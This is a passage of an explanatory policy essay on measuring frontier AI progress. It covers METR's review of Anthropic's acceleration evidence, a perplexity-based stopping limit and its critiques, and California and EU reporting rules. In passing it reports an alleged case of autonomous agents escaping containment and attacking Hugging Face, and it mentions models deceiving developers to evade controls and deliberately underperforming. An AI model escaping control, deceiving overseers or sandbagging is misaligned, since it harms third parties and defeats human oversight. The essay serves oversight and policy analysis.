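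The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. METR found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true factor is above two is between a third and a half.

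This evidence could also support a less dramatic view. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may have to wait a week for a training run.

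METR said it relied on more than the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic justified this by saying the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the risk METR was measuring. But withholding the details also suits a company with competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material each motive explains.

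The arrangement was still far better than no outside review. METR controlled its own conclusions and could say where redactions mattered. In its earlier review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. METR (2026) also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to its staff survey as a negative one. Such an error can matter in a small survey, and readers of the published summary could not have found it.

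Withholding evidence can mislead careful people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called the evidence on AI-accelerated research extremely limited and suggested private outside review. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates for fully automated AI research up to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

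They also converted METR's figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. A company that had promised to act when AI alone doubled its pace could say it had not reached its threshold. Anthropic's policy instead counts overall progress, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought the company had already met its threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

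### A limit based on perplexity

A single public number is attractive when there is so much disagreement about what tests mean. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.

To calculate perplexity, engineers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens:

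perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, its perplexity would be 2.9. This means the model would be about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity, here 1.07, is called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the chief scientist, says the next important range is 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI could reach as early as 2027. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%,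 and it would be about 50% in the next range. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

The proposal has several strengths. Perplexity requires no elicitation, because engineers read the probabilities directly. It gives a continuous trend where a benchmark saturates, and engineers can measure it before later training turns the model into a capable agent. It reflects not only bigger computers but also better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to computing power for that reason. OpenAI also made a sacrifice by publishing its figures, because they gave competitors useful information.

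Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. The biggest problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects his examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's index.

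| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same problem appears in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

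Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift the figure by how it arranges training or formats the test. Under a limit, a developer would want a *worse* loss. It could leave much of its code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage, which would produce a model that programs well despite a poor loss on code. Outsiders would find this as hard to detect as a self-driving company choosing easy roads to improve its figures.

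Finally, Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a strict limit would at best cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

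The figures also can't be compared between companies, because each company measures loss on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a lower loss may be due as much to the test code as to the model. Only the slopes of the curves can be compared. An outside body could fix this by keeping one secret text for every developer to test on, but that wouldn't answer Kaplan's other objections.

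Perplexity therefore seems well worth publishing as an early warning, but too weak to be the only limit. Kaplan wants to combine measures of AI's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wants evaluators inside the companies and independent testing. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals included neither.

### What California and the EU require

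Some reporting is already compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes broad duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) spells out how they can meet them.

| | California | European Union |
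|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to include those above 10²⁵ operations |
| On release | A public report; the largest developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | Under the code, a detailed report to the EU's AI Office |
| Use inside the company | The largest developers send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market; the code asks for assessment throughout a model's life |
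| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay" in the Act; two to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The public report that California's SB 53 requires is an improvement on what companies did voluntarily. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, write that Google released its safety report in April 2025, weeks after the model itself, and that an expert on AI governance called the report "meager". A developer covered by SB 53 must publish its report by the time it deploys the model.

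The EU's code focuses more on test quality. It calls for developers to use the best available elicitation methods, guard against models that deliberately underperform, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. But most of what developers report goes to officials, so the public may learn little.

California's law may also miss important models. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If his count includes all the later training, those models fall below the law's threshold, and the law does not require a published report with each new one. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Both thresholds become less reliable as developers learn to do more with less computing.

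The definitions of an incident differ even more. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days.

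On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. The Rupture Brief reports that the state also alleges hundreds of agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for more than two days. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true and nobody was hurt, most of the 80 events might still not have been reportable under California's definition, much as a Waymo car could drive through a construction zone without triggering a report.

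Neither law requires companies to publish exposure, such as the number of test runs, alongside incidents. Eighty losses of control would mean that the containment hardly worked if they came from a thousand runs, but would suggest a rare fault if they came from ten million. A regulator can't tell whether next year's total is better or worse without knowing the number of runs and having some idea of what the agents were doing.

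### Setting up a tracking regime

A regulator or a group of developers could avoid many of these problems by agreeing on the following steps before the next important result.

1. **Fix the definitions.** State what counts as success, who decides, and what happens at the threshold, including when the estimate's range straddles it. California let each company decide which takeovers safety had required, and nobody could compare the results. Anthropic's "factor of 2" caused trouble because 1.97 and "not yet 2" are practically the same measurement. The cost is rigidity, since a definition written today will miss some dangers that appear later. An annual review, with the old definition kept alongside the new one for a year, would limit the damage.

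2. **Publish exposure.** For a test, this means the exact version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and which safeguards were switched off. For incidents, it means the number of runs and the kind of work. California never collected miles by type of road, so even honest figures could not separate better cars from easier streets. With Mythos Preview, merely labeling the early version clearly would have prevented part of the argument. Full details can help competitors or attackers, so some should go only to a regulator. Good elicitation is also expensive, and a developer that pays for it gets a higher and less welcome score.

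3. **Use several measures that fail in different ways.** Perplexity needs no elicitation but misses later training. Task-based tests include later training but saturate, and records of real use are slow to arrive. Google's car project had four defensible rates for one fleet, and the choice among them changed how fast the cars seemed to improve. The cost, besides money, is that a developer can point to whichever measure suits it. The regime should therefore say beforehand which combination triggers action. For a danger, one high reading should be enough to require an explanation, even if the average is low.

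4. **Give outsiders access to the evidence.** METR's investigation used roughly half a year of one person's work, a trivial expense for a company of Anthropic's size. The greater cost is confidentiality. A regulator could reduce it by letting a second group of evaluators read the redacted evidence and publish only whether they agree. Access should not depend on the company's goodwill. For an October review of another part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It asked for no redactions, but a review that a company can suppress is weaker evidence when it is favorable, because an unfavorable one might never have appeared. With Waymo's simulations, outsiders had no access at all.

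5. **Record incidents, including those that hurt nobody.** Cruise's cars blocked streets and emergency crews for more than a year before one dragged a pedestrian, and none of that appeared in its disengagement rate. Anthropic found only in 2026 that one of its safety filters had had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. A log of small failures might have exposed it sooner. Such logs take staff time and fill up with trivial entries. They also tempt companies to look less hard, because the developer with the best monitoring will report the most incidents. Regulators should penalize concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and should never set a target for the total. Uber's target for miles between interventions is a warning of what can follow.

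6. **Set a date for retiring each measure.** California kept its disengagement reports for more than a decade, long after Waymo's public service had moved most of its driving out of them. AI tests wear out faster. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, went from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so there was almost nothing left to measure, as Understanding AI explains. Companies then stopped reporting it. A saturated danger test is worse than a saturated exam, because it can't show how far past the threshold a model has gone. By August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, and in November METR's Kinniment and colleagues wrote that such capabilities were getting harder to measure. Retiring a test breaks the trend, and its replacement may take months to build. Developers should therefore start on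 the replacement when the best model passes about half the tasks, and run both tests on several models before they drop the old one.
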